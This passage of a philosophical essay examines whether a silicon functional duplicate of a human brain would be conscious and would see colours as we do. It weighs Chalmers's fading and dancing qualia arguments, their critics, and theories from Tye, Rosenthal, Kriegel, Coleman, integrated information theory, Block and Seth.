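Chalmers gives two reasons for not claiming more. First, fading and dancing qualia seem conceivable, however unlikely. Second, even if they were inconceivable, the arguments begin from the empirical fact that some brains are conscious, so they could establish at most that if one system with organization *F* has a certain experience, then every system with *F* has it. They don't explain why *F* brings any experience, or why it brings that particular one. He expects a more basic theory to do that.

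The neuron-replacement arguments also leave open how many laws there are. If the arguments succeed, *S* drops out of *L*(*F*, *S*), but one law could still determine presence from *F* while another determined character from *F*. Since both laws would have the same input, though, we would lose the main reason for believing there are two.

### Are the two circuits really the same?

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, denies that replacement would preserve a person's fine-grained organization. Functional similarity comes in degrees, and he thinks it makes no sense to ask for a perfect functional duplicate in a different material. A chip might respond a millisecond late, or two processes might fall slightly out of step. These differences would accumulate as surgeons replaced more neurons, and experience could change with them, first a little and then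 a lot. In the dancing case, he thinks the differences would be visible from outside, whether or not the subject noticed them.

Chalmers has replied that because neurons are noisy, a chip doesn't have to reproduce exactly what a neuron would have done, so long as its response falls within the range the neuron might have produced. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change through their own activity, so a chip that stays within the range on one occasion may not change as the neuron would over thousands of occasions.

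This objection weakens both arguments, so it doesn't help someone who wants to keep the conclusion about presence and reject the one about character. It doesn't support a substrate-based character law either. If silicon always changes the organization slightly, any change in experience might be due to that change in organization. Chalmers's law *E* = *L*(*F*) could be true of a silicon near-duplicate whose experiences were rather different from ours, because its *F* would be different.

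Others keep the link between organization and experience but restrict which organization counts or how it must be implemented. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends a version of organizational invariance that counts only organization belonging to the system itself, not what an observer reads into it. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, suggests that a computer might have the right organization but not be conscious because it implements that organization in the wrong way. Such restrictions make a presence law apply to fewer machines, but they give no reason to think that a qualifying silicon machine would experience blue where a brain with the same organization experiences red.

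### Would she remember the old colour?

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) reply specifically to the dancing argument in *Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument*. They agree that it would be very implausible for someone to experience a change and report none, but they deny that flipping the switch would make anyone experience a change. The experience before the flip differs from the experience after it, but it doesn't follow that either includes a shift from red to blue.

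To notice that the apple has changed colour, the woman has to remember how it looked before. Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that her brain reconstructs an old experience rather than storing it, and that it does so with some of the same mechanisms in the visual cortex that produce her present experience. After the flip, those mechanisms are silicon, so the apple looks blue to her and she remembers it as having always looked blue. When the switch flips back, the apple looks red and she remembers it as having always looked red.

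They add a more general argument. Any experience of change would have to depend on the physical state of the system that now includes the silicon circuit. That system could have been in exactly the same state if its visual cortex had always been silicon, and then it would have had no change to experience. So it doesn't experience one now. (This assumes that history makes no difference except through its physical effects, which Chalmers accepts.)

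On this reply, the dancing case is less strange than the fading case. Joe is wrong about his present experience, whereas the woman is wrong only about her past experience. She is right about how the apple looks now and right that this matches her memory. Someone can therefore insist that rational people know their present experiences and still allow that changing the substrate might make their memories of earlier ones false.

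This reasoning works less well if we can experience change without remembering. When a traffic light turns from green to red, we seem to see it change, not just see red and remember green. Perhaps a single experience lasts a fraction of a second. If the switch flipped partway through, part of the experience would depend on neurons and part on silicon, and the experience might contain both colours.

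### A wall that is half red and half blue

We can avoid questions about memory by considering a difference between two parts of an experience at the same time. In *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia*, a man named Fred is told that only the right-hand side of his experience will dance. Suppose surgeons replace only the circuits that process the right half of the woman's visual field, and leave the replacements in place. She looks at a plain red wall.

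If the character law applies to each circuit separately, the left half of the wall looks red to her and the right half looks blue. Since her organization is unchanged, she says the wall is the same colour all over and believes it looks that way. She is wrong about an obvious feature of her present experience, not about how it compares with her past experience, and Joe's mistakes were no worse.

Anyone who accepts the fading argument can't accept such a case. The intermediate systems in Chalmers's concession keep the structure of experience only if all the colours shift together, and that depends on the order in which the surgeons replace the neurons. The character law must therefore take the substrate of the whole visual system, or the whole brain, as its input.

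### A law about the whole brain

A law that applied to the whole brain could make the colours drift. If a tenth of the brain were silicon, every hue would shift a tenth of the way from its old place to its new one, and the two halves of the wall would still look alike. This requires a colour space with enough symmetry, or enough unseen colours, to keep its structure intact during the shift. Oddly, replacing only the neurons that move the woman's toes would slightly change how apples looked to her. Even if the law applied only to the visual system, replacing the circuits for the right half of the wall would change how the left half looked.

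Alternatively, the colours might stay the same until some proportion of the brain was silicon and then all change at once. Replacing one neuron could then turn every red experience blue. But the argument that experience would remain present relied partly on the claim that it would not vanish at a single step, because nature doesn't contain such jumps. If the law governing the character of experience allows jumps, it is hard to see why experience couldn't also vanish at a single step.

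In 2024 Sebastián and Martínez suggested how experience might disappear suddenly under a smooth law. In their example, which Mogensen discusses, the vividness of experience, *H*, changes over time at the rate

*LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵,

where *L* corresponds to the number of active neurons. When *L* is −¼, vividness can remain steady at √½, or about 0.71. If *L* falls any lower, the only steady value is 0. A tiny loss of neurons can thus take someone from fairly vivid experience to none. Mogensen objects that we have no reason to think vividness obeys this equation, and that *H* still passes through every value on its way down. A similar law for hue would take the apple quickly through purple, and would again need experience at one moment as an input to experience at the next.

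Mogensen prefers to defend sudden disappearance with an analogy. Suppose you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over, pressing more lightly each time. The writing fades, but it still describes bright yellow socks until there is no sentence left. Likewise, the physical basis of an experience might degrade while the experience stays vivid until it disappears. The analogy makes it easier to believe that replacing neurons with silicon could abolish experience. It doesn't support a law on which the replacement suddenly changes an experience of red to one of blue, because writing the sentence more faintly never changes the colour it describes.

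Mogensen's main reply to the fading argument relies on vagueness. Suppose that the woman's experience simply is a certain pattern of activity across her brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less clear that this is *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some stage it is unsettled whether the statue is a bronze of Aristotle, though it is never a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, it is unsettled whether Joe has the woman's vivid experience, though he definitely has no other experience. So he is not a definitely conscious person with a false belief about a faded experience.

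For this to work, the parts of an experience must be conscious only as parts of the whole. Otherwise, replacing just the neurons for vision would leave the woman definitely conscious and definitely without visual experience, while she insisted she could see. Mogensen points out that Chalmers accepts this kind of holism, with some caveats.

If Mogensen is right, the material affects whether there is any experience but never changes what the experience is like, which is the reverse of the two-law view. But a two-law theorist could apply the idea of vagueness to the character law, saying that brains see red, that silicon machines see blue, and that it is vague where brains end. In the middle of the series, the woman would be definitely conscious, but it would be unsettled whether the apple looked red or blue to her. If this middle stretch covered more than a tenth of the series, no switch of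 a tenth would take her from a definitely red experience to a definitely blue one.

This avoids the jump, but it is harder to accept than Mogensen's view. His Joe is not definitely conscious, whereas the woman in the middle of this series definitely is, and yet there is no fact about which of two vivid and very different colours she sees. We found no good example of indeterminacy on that scale. A dualist who wants exact fundamental laws would also have trouble with a law whose input is as vague as "being a brain".

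The most stable way to accept the fading argument and reject the dancing argument is to suppose that experienced colours change gradually with the composition of the whole visual system, and that memories of them change too. Then no conscious subject is badly wrong about her present experience, and no single neuron makes a dramatic difference. The position is consistent, but it was designed to withstand the thought experiments, and nothing else suggests that colours depend on material this way. Chalmers's law *E* = *L*(*F*) gives the same results about whether experience is present and how it is structured, without shifting colours or false memories.

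## Theories that separate or unite presence and character

Several philosophers give one explanation of why a system is conscious at all and another of what its experience is like. They seldom call these explanations laws, but their theories have consequences for the case of a silicon isomorph looking at a tomato. The theories also show whether the two explanations can be independent or whether one depends on the other.

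### Tye's consciousness*

Michael Tye defended physicalist theories of experience for most of his career but now calls himself a panpsychist. Tye (2023) explains why in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Panpsychism*. He thinks that it is never vague whether there is any experience, but that every plausible physical candidate for consciousness is vague. For example, Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that consciousness depends on neurons oscillating about 40 times a second, but nothing makes exactly 40 a better candidate than 40.0001. Tye infers that consciousness isn't identical to anything physical. He also finds it hard to believe that something sharp and non-physical suddenly appeared during evolution when brains met a vague condition, so he concludes that the key ingredient was always present in the smallest parts of matter.

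Tye calls this ingredient consciousness*, and it has no kinds and no content. He compares it with belief. You can believe that it is raining and also want it to be raining. The content is the same, so something else must make the first state a belief. Similarly, a conscious state has consciousness* and also represents something, and what it represents fixes what it is like. An experience of red is a conscious* state that represents red. A speedometer represents speeds without being conscious, while on Tye's view an electron has consciousness* but represents nothing.

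This is a version of the conjunctive model, which faced the problem that something might be conscious in no specific way. Some readers of Tye's 2021 book, *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness*, think he accepts that possibility for electrons, so that there is something it is like to be one, but nothing in particular. In the later essay he denies that anything at the fundamental level is conscious, so an electron has one ingredient of experience but no experience. That avoids the problem, but Tye's argument began from the claim that *consciousness* is never vague. If consciousness* isn't enough for consciousness, we need a further reason to think that consciousness* is never vague either.

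On Tye's view, a brain state is conscious only if it gets consciousness* from its particles. He thinks this happens by a law of nature when the state belongs to a global workspace, which broadcasts the state's content to the systems for reasoning, memory and report. He compares this to a troupe of graceful dancers, which is graceful as a whole only if the dancers are arranged in the right way. A rock's particles all have consciousness*, but the rock isn't conscious because it has no workspace.

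The two factors are not fully independent, because a workspace can broadcast a state only if the state has content. Anything larger than a particle therefore receives consciousness* only if it already represents something. Tye's theory has no counterpart to the machine made of water pipes, which was conscious under one law but had no character assigned by any law, because his condition for presence already includes what gives an experience its character.

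Closer To Truth's *Tye’s Irreducible Consciousness*, a summary that Tye has checked, reports the main objections to his theory. Papineau argues that it is vague whether a state belongs to a workspace, so any exact point at which consciousness* transfers would be as arbitrary as the sharp lines Tye rejects. The answer in Tye's essay is that the transfer happens only when a state *definitely* belongs to the workspace. He imagines a nightclub that admits only good-looking people. Someone borderline good-looking doesn't get in, and everyone is either inside or outside. But "definitely" seems vague too. If we built up a workspace one neuron at a time, there might be no first neuron at which it definitely counted as one.

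Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget object that Tye leaves the transfer unexplained. They also disagree with him about unclear experiences. When a dentist starts drilling before the anaesthetic has fully worked, you may be unable to say whether you feel pain or pressure, and Tye thinks there may be no fact about which it is. Mendelovici and Bourget reply that the experience still feels a fully determinate way. This seems right, and it is what we said about the turquoise wall.

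Tye doesn't discuss machines in the essay, but his theory implies that if the woman has a global workspace, her silicon isomorph is conscious. The isomorph would have a global workspace too, and its particles have consciousness* as hers do. Tye has long held that an inner state represents the property it tracks, which is roughly the one that normally causes it. Ripe tomatoes cause the same functional state in the isomorph as in the woman, so on his view they look red to it.

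On Tye's theory, the substrate makes no difference, but the surroundings can. Suppose engineers build a second isomorph with colour-inverting lenses over its eyes, so that the state that tracks red in the first machine has always tracked blue in this one. When both machines are in that state, they have the same inner organization and say "red", but the second has a blue experience. If *W* stands for a system's surroundings and history, Tye's theory has the form *E* = *L*(*F*, *W*). As on the two-law view, organization fixes that there is an experience and leaves some of its character open, but on Tye's theory the environment settles the rest.

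### Rosenthal and Kriegel on awareness of one's own states

David Rosenthal thinks mental qualities, such as the red quality of a sensation, can occur without consciousness. For example, a colour might flash too briefly for someone to report it and still affect how quickly she responds to the next one. On his higher-order thought theory, a sensation becomes conscious when the person has a suitable thought that she is having it. He identifies the qualities by their role in telling things apart. A sensation has a red quality if its place among her other colour sensations matches red's place among the colours she can distinguish.

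Rosenthal separates qualities from consciousness, but he doesn't separate presence from character, because a person's thought about her sensation supplies both. Suppose that she has a sensation with a blue quality and her thought represents it as red. Rosenthal holds that her experience is like seeing red, and that it would be even if she had the thought without any sensation. The unconscious quality matters mainly because it usually causes an accurate thought.

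His theory does offer a new way to reach answer (a), on which a system is conscious but its experience has no determinate character. If an experience's character depends on the thought about it, a less specific thought should make the experience less specific. Rosenthal points out that people who learn the vocabulary of wine tasting come to notice differences they previously missed. A creature whose only thought about itself was that it was in some sensory state would seem to have an experience with hardly any character. This wouldn't apply to the isomorph, because its thoughts about its sensations are as detailed as the woman's. On Rosenthal's account, thoughts and discriminations both depend on functional organization, so the isomorph consciously sees red.

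Uriah Kriegel draws the distinction closest in wording to the one between presence and character. When I look at the sky, there is a bluish way it is like for me. Kriegel calls the bluish part the qualitative character of the experience and the "for me" part its subjective character. He holds that a state is conscious at all because it has subjective character, while its qualitative character makes it the kind of experience it is.

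Kriegel thinks that a state has subjective character because it represents itself in the right way. Rosenthal posits two states, a sensation and a thought about it, whereas Kriegel combines them into one. This makes it harder for awareness to occur with nothing to be aware of. A state can represent the sky without representing itself, so the basis of qualitative character can occur without consciousness. It is less clear whether a state could represent only itself. Such a state would have subjective character without any colour, sound or feeling. Someone who takes reports of pure awareness literally might welcome that possibility, but it is hard to see what the state would represent.

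Whether the tomato looks red to the isomorph depends on how Kriegel's account of qualities applies to silicon. He thinks colour experiences represent things as having the power to produce certain responses in perceivers. If we define the responses by their functional roles, the isomorph's experience can represent the same power as the woman's does. If we define them as responses of neurons, the isomorph's experience might instead represent the tomato's power to affect silicon, which would give it a different quality. In that case organization would settle that the isomorph was conscious, and the substrate would help settle what its experience was like.

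### Qualities that nobody experiences

Sam Coleman accepts a higher-order account of awareness but doesn't believe that thoughts can create redness. In *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism*, Coleman (2016) defends "panqualityism", the view that matter ultimately consists of qualities. These are just like the redness and painfulness we experience, but they usually exist without anyone experiencing them, as many people believe a tomato's redness does when nobody is looking at it. Coleman is not a panpsychist, because he thinks that experience is always for a subject and that particles aren't subjects.

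Awareness requires the right kind of organization, such as a brain has. In Coleman's 2015 version of this account, a higher-order state "quotes" a sensory quality rather than describing it. Closer To Truth's *Coleman’s Panqualityism* compares this to a frame displaying a painting. The quality is part of the state of awareness, so awareness can't misrepresent it the way Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts can. Coleman suggests that a person experiences many qualities together because she has a single, very large higher-order thought at each moment that includes them all. Her thought can't include the qualities in someone else's brain, so the two people's experiences remain separate.

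Awareness requires qualities, since a frame with nothing in it displays nothing, but most qualities exist without awareness. This accounts for two of our earlier cases of mismatch. The machine made of water pipes has qualities to be aware of because water, like everything else, has qualities. The calculator's pattern of charge has a quality too, but the calculator has no higher-order state to display it, so nobody experiences it.

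The silicon isomorph has the same higher-order organization as the woman, so it is conscious. It is aware of the qualities of silicon circuits, which may differ from those of neurons. Panqualityism is the best-developed theory we have found that produces this two-law pattern. The theory also needs no separate presence law, because if awareness is simply a functional relation to qualities, the right organization guarantees awareness.

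We might still wonder why the qualities in the silicon should resemble one another in the way the isomorph's judgments suggest. The chips might have the same quality when the isomorph sees a tomato as when it sees a lime. Coleman faces a similar question about brains, because the visual field seems to be structured very differently from the brain. He suggests that the higher-order system simplifies the raw qualities and adjusts their structure, so that what we experience matches our surroundings better than it matches our neurons. If so, the substrate supplies the raw qualities but does not determine character alone, because organization helps to determine what experience is like as well as whether there is any.

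Coleman also has to explain how a few basic qualities combine into the ones we know. He quotes Lucretius, who advised perfumers to start with an odourless oil, because a scented one would taint the perfume. Likewise, if particles have fixed qualities, those qualities should show up in everything the particles compose. Pink is neither red nor white, so it isn't obvious how red and white could both survive in it. It is even harder to see how the same ingredients could produce the smell of roses in one arrangement and the blue of the sky in another.

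Coleman answers that there may be basic qualities between the senses, which we can't imagine, and whose combinations would take us from any quality to any other. He admits that nobody has worked this out. If he is right, seeing red and hearing a bell are regions of one continuous space, and we would lose one of the main reasons for doubting that being conscious is a determinable. Sight and hearing could still occur separately.

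Chalmers objects that panqualityism leaves out awareness. He thinks we can coherently conceive of "awareness zombies", creatures that have all our qualities and higher-order thoughts but are not aware of anything. Ordinary philosophical zombies lack the qualities as well. His reason is that being aware has a feel of its own, which no functional state could provide. Coleman doubts that there is such a feel. If Chalmers is right, Coleman still needs a law connecting organization to awareness, and it would be a presence law.

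### Qualia as determinates of physical properties

*Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship* (Coleman, 2025) applies the idea of determinables directly to mind and matter. Stephen Yablo had suggested that mental properties are determinables and physical properties are their determinates. On Yablo's view, having certain neurons fire is one specific way of being in pain, and a silicon system could be in pain in a different way.

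Coleman suggests the reverse, that physical properties, as science describes them, are the determinables and qualia make them fully specific. This would explain why a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision, but has never seen red, can't work out what red looks like. Similarly, you can't work out that a figure is isosceles from the fact that it is a triangle, however many facts of that kind you know. That doesn't make being isosceles separate from being a triangle, and Coleman thinks that qualia needn't be separate from physical properties either.

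If the physical determinable is a functional organization, then that organization is the general property, and each system with it has it in a specific qualitative way. This is very close to the idea that function fixes the general property and substrate the specific one, but it differs from the two-law view in two respects.

The determinable here is a physical property, whereas a presence law concerns the property of being conscious. Coleman leaves open whether the qualities have to be conscious. If they don't, the isomorph's organization guarantees that it has some quality or other, but not that it is conscious. Coleman also finds it hard to understand how anyone could experience a merely determinable quality, so the proposal doesn't support answer (a) either.

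The other difference concerns the substrate. Silicon, as physics and chemistry describe it, is also a determinable on this proposal. Even a description of every atom in the isomorph would leave its qualities open. Coleman suggests adding a rule that runs from qualities to physical structure, so that states with the same quality always have the same structure. If *Q* is quality and *P* is physical structure, then

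*P* = *g*(*Q*).

By this rule, a difference in *P* requires a difference in *Q*. If *P* includes the chemistry of neurons and silicon, the tomato can't look exactly the same to the isomorph and the woman, but if *P* covers only the organization they share, it can. Coleman accepts that his view conflicts with the common idea that different physical states can realize the same mental property. But two systems with the same *P* may have different values of *Q*, so the rule allows two isomorphs that are identical atom for atom to see different colours. To exclude that, he would need a second rule by which physical structure determines quality, which would be a character law.

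### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his colleagues try to derive presence and character from the same thing. Their integrated information theory (IIT) begins with properties that they think every conceivable experience must have, including being specific. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of waking up and seeing a white bedroom wall, which is "this one experience, not a generic one". IIT therefore rules out answer (a) from the start.

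They then look for a physical counterpart to each property. Experience is unified, for instance, so they require that a conscious system's causal powers can't reduce to those of its separate parts. Suppose two units are each either on or off, and at every tick each copies the other's state. You can then predict the pair's next state exactly from its present one, which gives you 2 bits of information if all four states are equally likely. Now suppose we cut the connections between the units and feed each one random signals instead. You can no longer predict anything about either unit's next state from its own present state, so the cut has destroyed both bits. If each unit had been copying its own state, it would have carried 1 bit about its own future, and the cut would have destroyed nothing.

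The official measure, φₛ, covers causes as well as effects, and takes in all the ways of dividing the system. A set of units is conscious if its φₛ is higher than that of any overlapping set. Its experience is then identical to its "cause–effect structure", which consists of everything that its groups of units specify about the past and future, together with how these overlap.

*Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes how supporters of IIT connect the structure of a system to two features of experience. In a grid of connected units, groups of neighbouring units overlap as the regions of a visual field do, and supporters use this to explain why vision feels spatial. A chain whose connections all run one way has a directed structure, which they relate to the feeling that time flows.

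In the terms we have been using, IIT has the shape of a one-law view, although Albantakis and colleagues claim an identity between experience and structure where a dualist would have a law. The theory uses one measure to find the conscious system and a further calculation to find its experience, which might suggest two laws, but both calculations use the same input, the probabilities with which the units move from state to state. Having a structure is also one of the requirements for being conscious. *The Fundamental Tension in Integrated Information Theory 4.0's Realist Idealism*, a critique of the theory, describes these requirements as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. Barrett and colleagues add that IIT allows an experience with a single component but not one with no components. So under IIT, a system cannot be conscious while the character of its experience remains to be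 settled.

According to IIT, functional isomorphs can differ in consciousness, but this depends on what the isomorph copies. Two machines can give the same outputs for the same inputs and have quite different cause–effect structures. Graham Findlay and colleagues therefore argued in 2024 that a computer could simulate a conscious system perfectly without sharing its experience. Chalmers's isomorph is a harder case because it also copies the causal relations among the neurons. If neurons and the chips that replace them are the right units to consider, both systems have the same transition probabilities and therefore the same cause–effect structure, so the tomato looks the same to both.

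But the units must be the ones that maximize integrated information, as Barrett and colleagues explain, and the same rule sets the length of a time step and what counts as a different state. The units might be neurons over hundredths of a second in the woman and transistors over billionths of a second in the isomorph. The isomorph's experience could then have a structure that had nothing to do with tomatoes, or the machine could divide into many tiny conscious systems, none of which was the one that seemed to be talking. The substrate would affect presence and character together, through its causal powers at a scale that the functional description leaves out.

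Nobody can check which of these is true. Barrett and colleagues say that IIT's main measure of consciousness, Φ, is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one. Researchers have used proxies instead. When they stimulate an awake person's brain with a magnetic pulse, the electrical response is varied and widespread, but in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it is uniform and stays near the site. IIT predicts this difference, but Barrett and colleagues think the results fit weaker versions of IIT equally well, and arguably some rival theories. Work on colour is still under way, so IIT doesn't yet explain why a tomato looks red rather than blue, even to a human.

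### Information with two aspects

In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers suggests what a more basic law might look like. He starts from the idea of an information space, a set of possible states with a pattern of similarities and differences. A light switch can sit at many angles, but the lamp is either on or off, so the switch realizes a space with two states. Human colour vision realizes a much richer, three-dimensional space. Chalmers notes that our colour experiences form a space with the same structure as the one in the visual system. He suggests that this is because information has two aspects, one physical and one phenomenal.

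The isomorph realizes the same information as the woman, so on this proposal its experiences have the same structure as hers. But the principle doesn't settle which qualities have that structure, since colours no human has seen could have the same pattern of similarities. Chalmers needs the dancing qualia argument, or something like it, to conclude that the tomato looks red to the isomorph.

The proposal unites presence and character only if all information has a phenomenal aspect. In that case, every system that realizes information is conscious, and we need no further condition for presence. Chalmers takes this possibility seriously, even though it implies that a thermostat has some very simple experience. If only some information has a phenomenal aspect, something must determine which, and this would be a separate condition for presence. That condition would restrict the law about structure,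 just as the condition of being conscious restricted the character law when we tried to repair the two-law view. Chalmers regards the whole proposal as speculative and leaves open whether all information has a phenomenal aspect.

### Does the material decide whether there is experience?

So far we have mostly asked whether the substrate affects what an experience is like. In 2025 Ned Block and the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that the substrate may determine whether there is any experience, which would make a silicon isomorph a case of absent qualia.

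Block's article *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* distinguishes the computations a brain carries out from the biological mechanisms that carry them out. Consciousness might depend on the mechanisms, such as the electrochemical processes in neurons, even if something else could do the same computations. Block made the same point with his hydraulic computer, but here he proposes it as a live scientific hypothesis. He also notes that our reasons for attributing consciousness to simple animals may be reasons for doubting that computers have it, and vice versa. Simple animals have mechanisms like ours but do much less with them, while a computer might do much of what we do with quite different mechanisms.

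Seth, one of Barrett's co-authors, defends "biological naturalism" in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, suggesting that consciousness depends on being alive. A computer's program is separate from its hardware, but he doubts that we can separate what a brain does from what it is, because its activity is bound up with metabolism and keeping the body alive. He also points out that simulating a storm doesn't make anything wet. That comparison works better against a program that simulates a brain than against our isomorph, whose parts have the same causal relations as neurons. His better point against the isomorph, which Godfrey-Smith also makes, is that silicon might never reproduce those relations closely enough.

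In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2025) also considers whether experience needs biological processes that silicon can't replicate. Mogensen concludes from his criticisms of the fading qualia argument only that we should be less confident that systems made of very different materials can be conscious. That seems about right, since these arguments give us reasons to doubt that the isomorph is conscious, but no one has identified a biological process and shown that experience requires it.

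Block and Seth are mainly concerned with presence. Someone could combine their views with the idea that organization fixes character, so that biology determines whether there is any experience and organization determines what it is like. This would be the two-law view in reverse. Its version of the pipe machine would be a blade of grass, which would be conscious if being alive were enough for consciousness, but might have no organization that could give its experience a character. The natural solution is that being alive is necessary for consciousness but not enough, and that a living thing also needs the right organization. Presence would then depend on both substrate and organization.

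It would also be odd if biological mechanisms mattered so much to whether a pain hurts but not at all to how it hurts. If the chemistry of neurons determines whether there is any experience, we should expect some changes in that chemistry to change what the experience is like.

### Verdicts on the tomato machine

The table assumes that the isomorph is in the woman's ordinary surroundings and really does share her fine-grained organization.

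| Theory | Source of presence | Source of character | Verdict on the isomorph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness* plus representation | Consciousness*, transferred to states in a global workspace | The properties that the state represents | Conscious, sees red |
| Higher-order thought | A thought about one's own sensation | How the thought represents the sensation | Conscious, sees red |
| Self-representation | A state's representing itself | Representing things' powers to affect perceivers | Conscious if self-representation is functional; red only if the responses are too |
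| Panqualityism | Higher-order awareness | Qualities in the matter, partly rearranged by the higher-order system | Conscious, may not see red |
| Qualia as determinates of physical properties | Left open | The quality that makes a physical property specific | Has some quality, perhaps not one the woman could have |
| Integrated information | A maximum of integrated information | The cause–effect structure of the same system | The same as the woman's if the relevant units match; otherwise different or absent |
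| Double-aspect information | Information, either all or some of it | The structure of the information, with the rest left open | Conscious if its information has a phenomenal aspect; same structure, and red if the dancing argument works |
| Biological views | Living or neural processes, perhaps with the right organization | Mostly left open | Probably not conscious |
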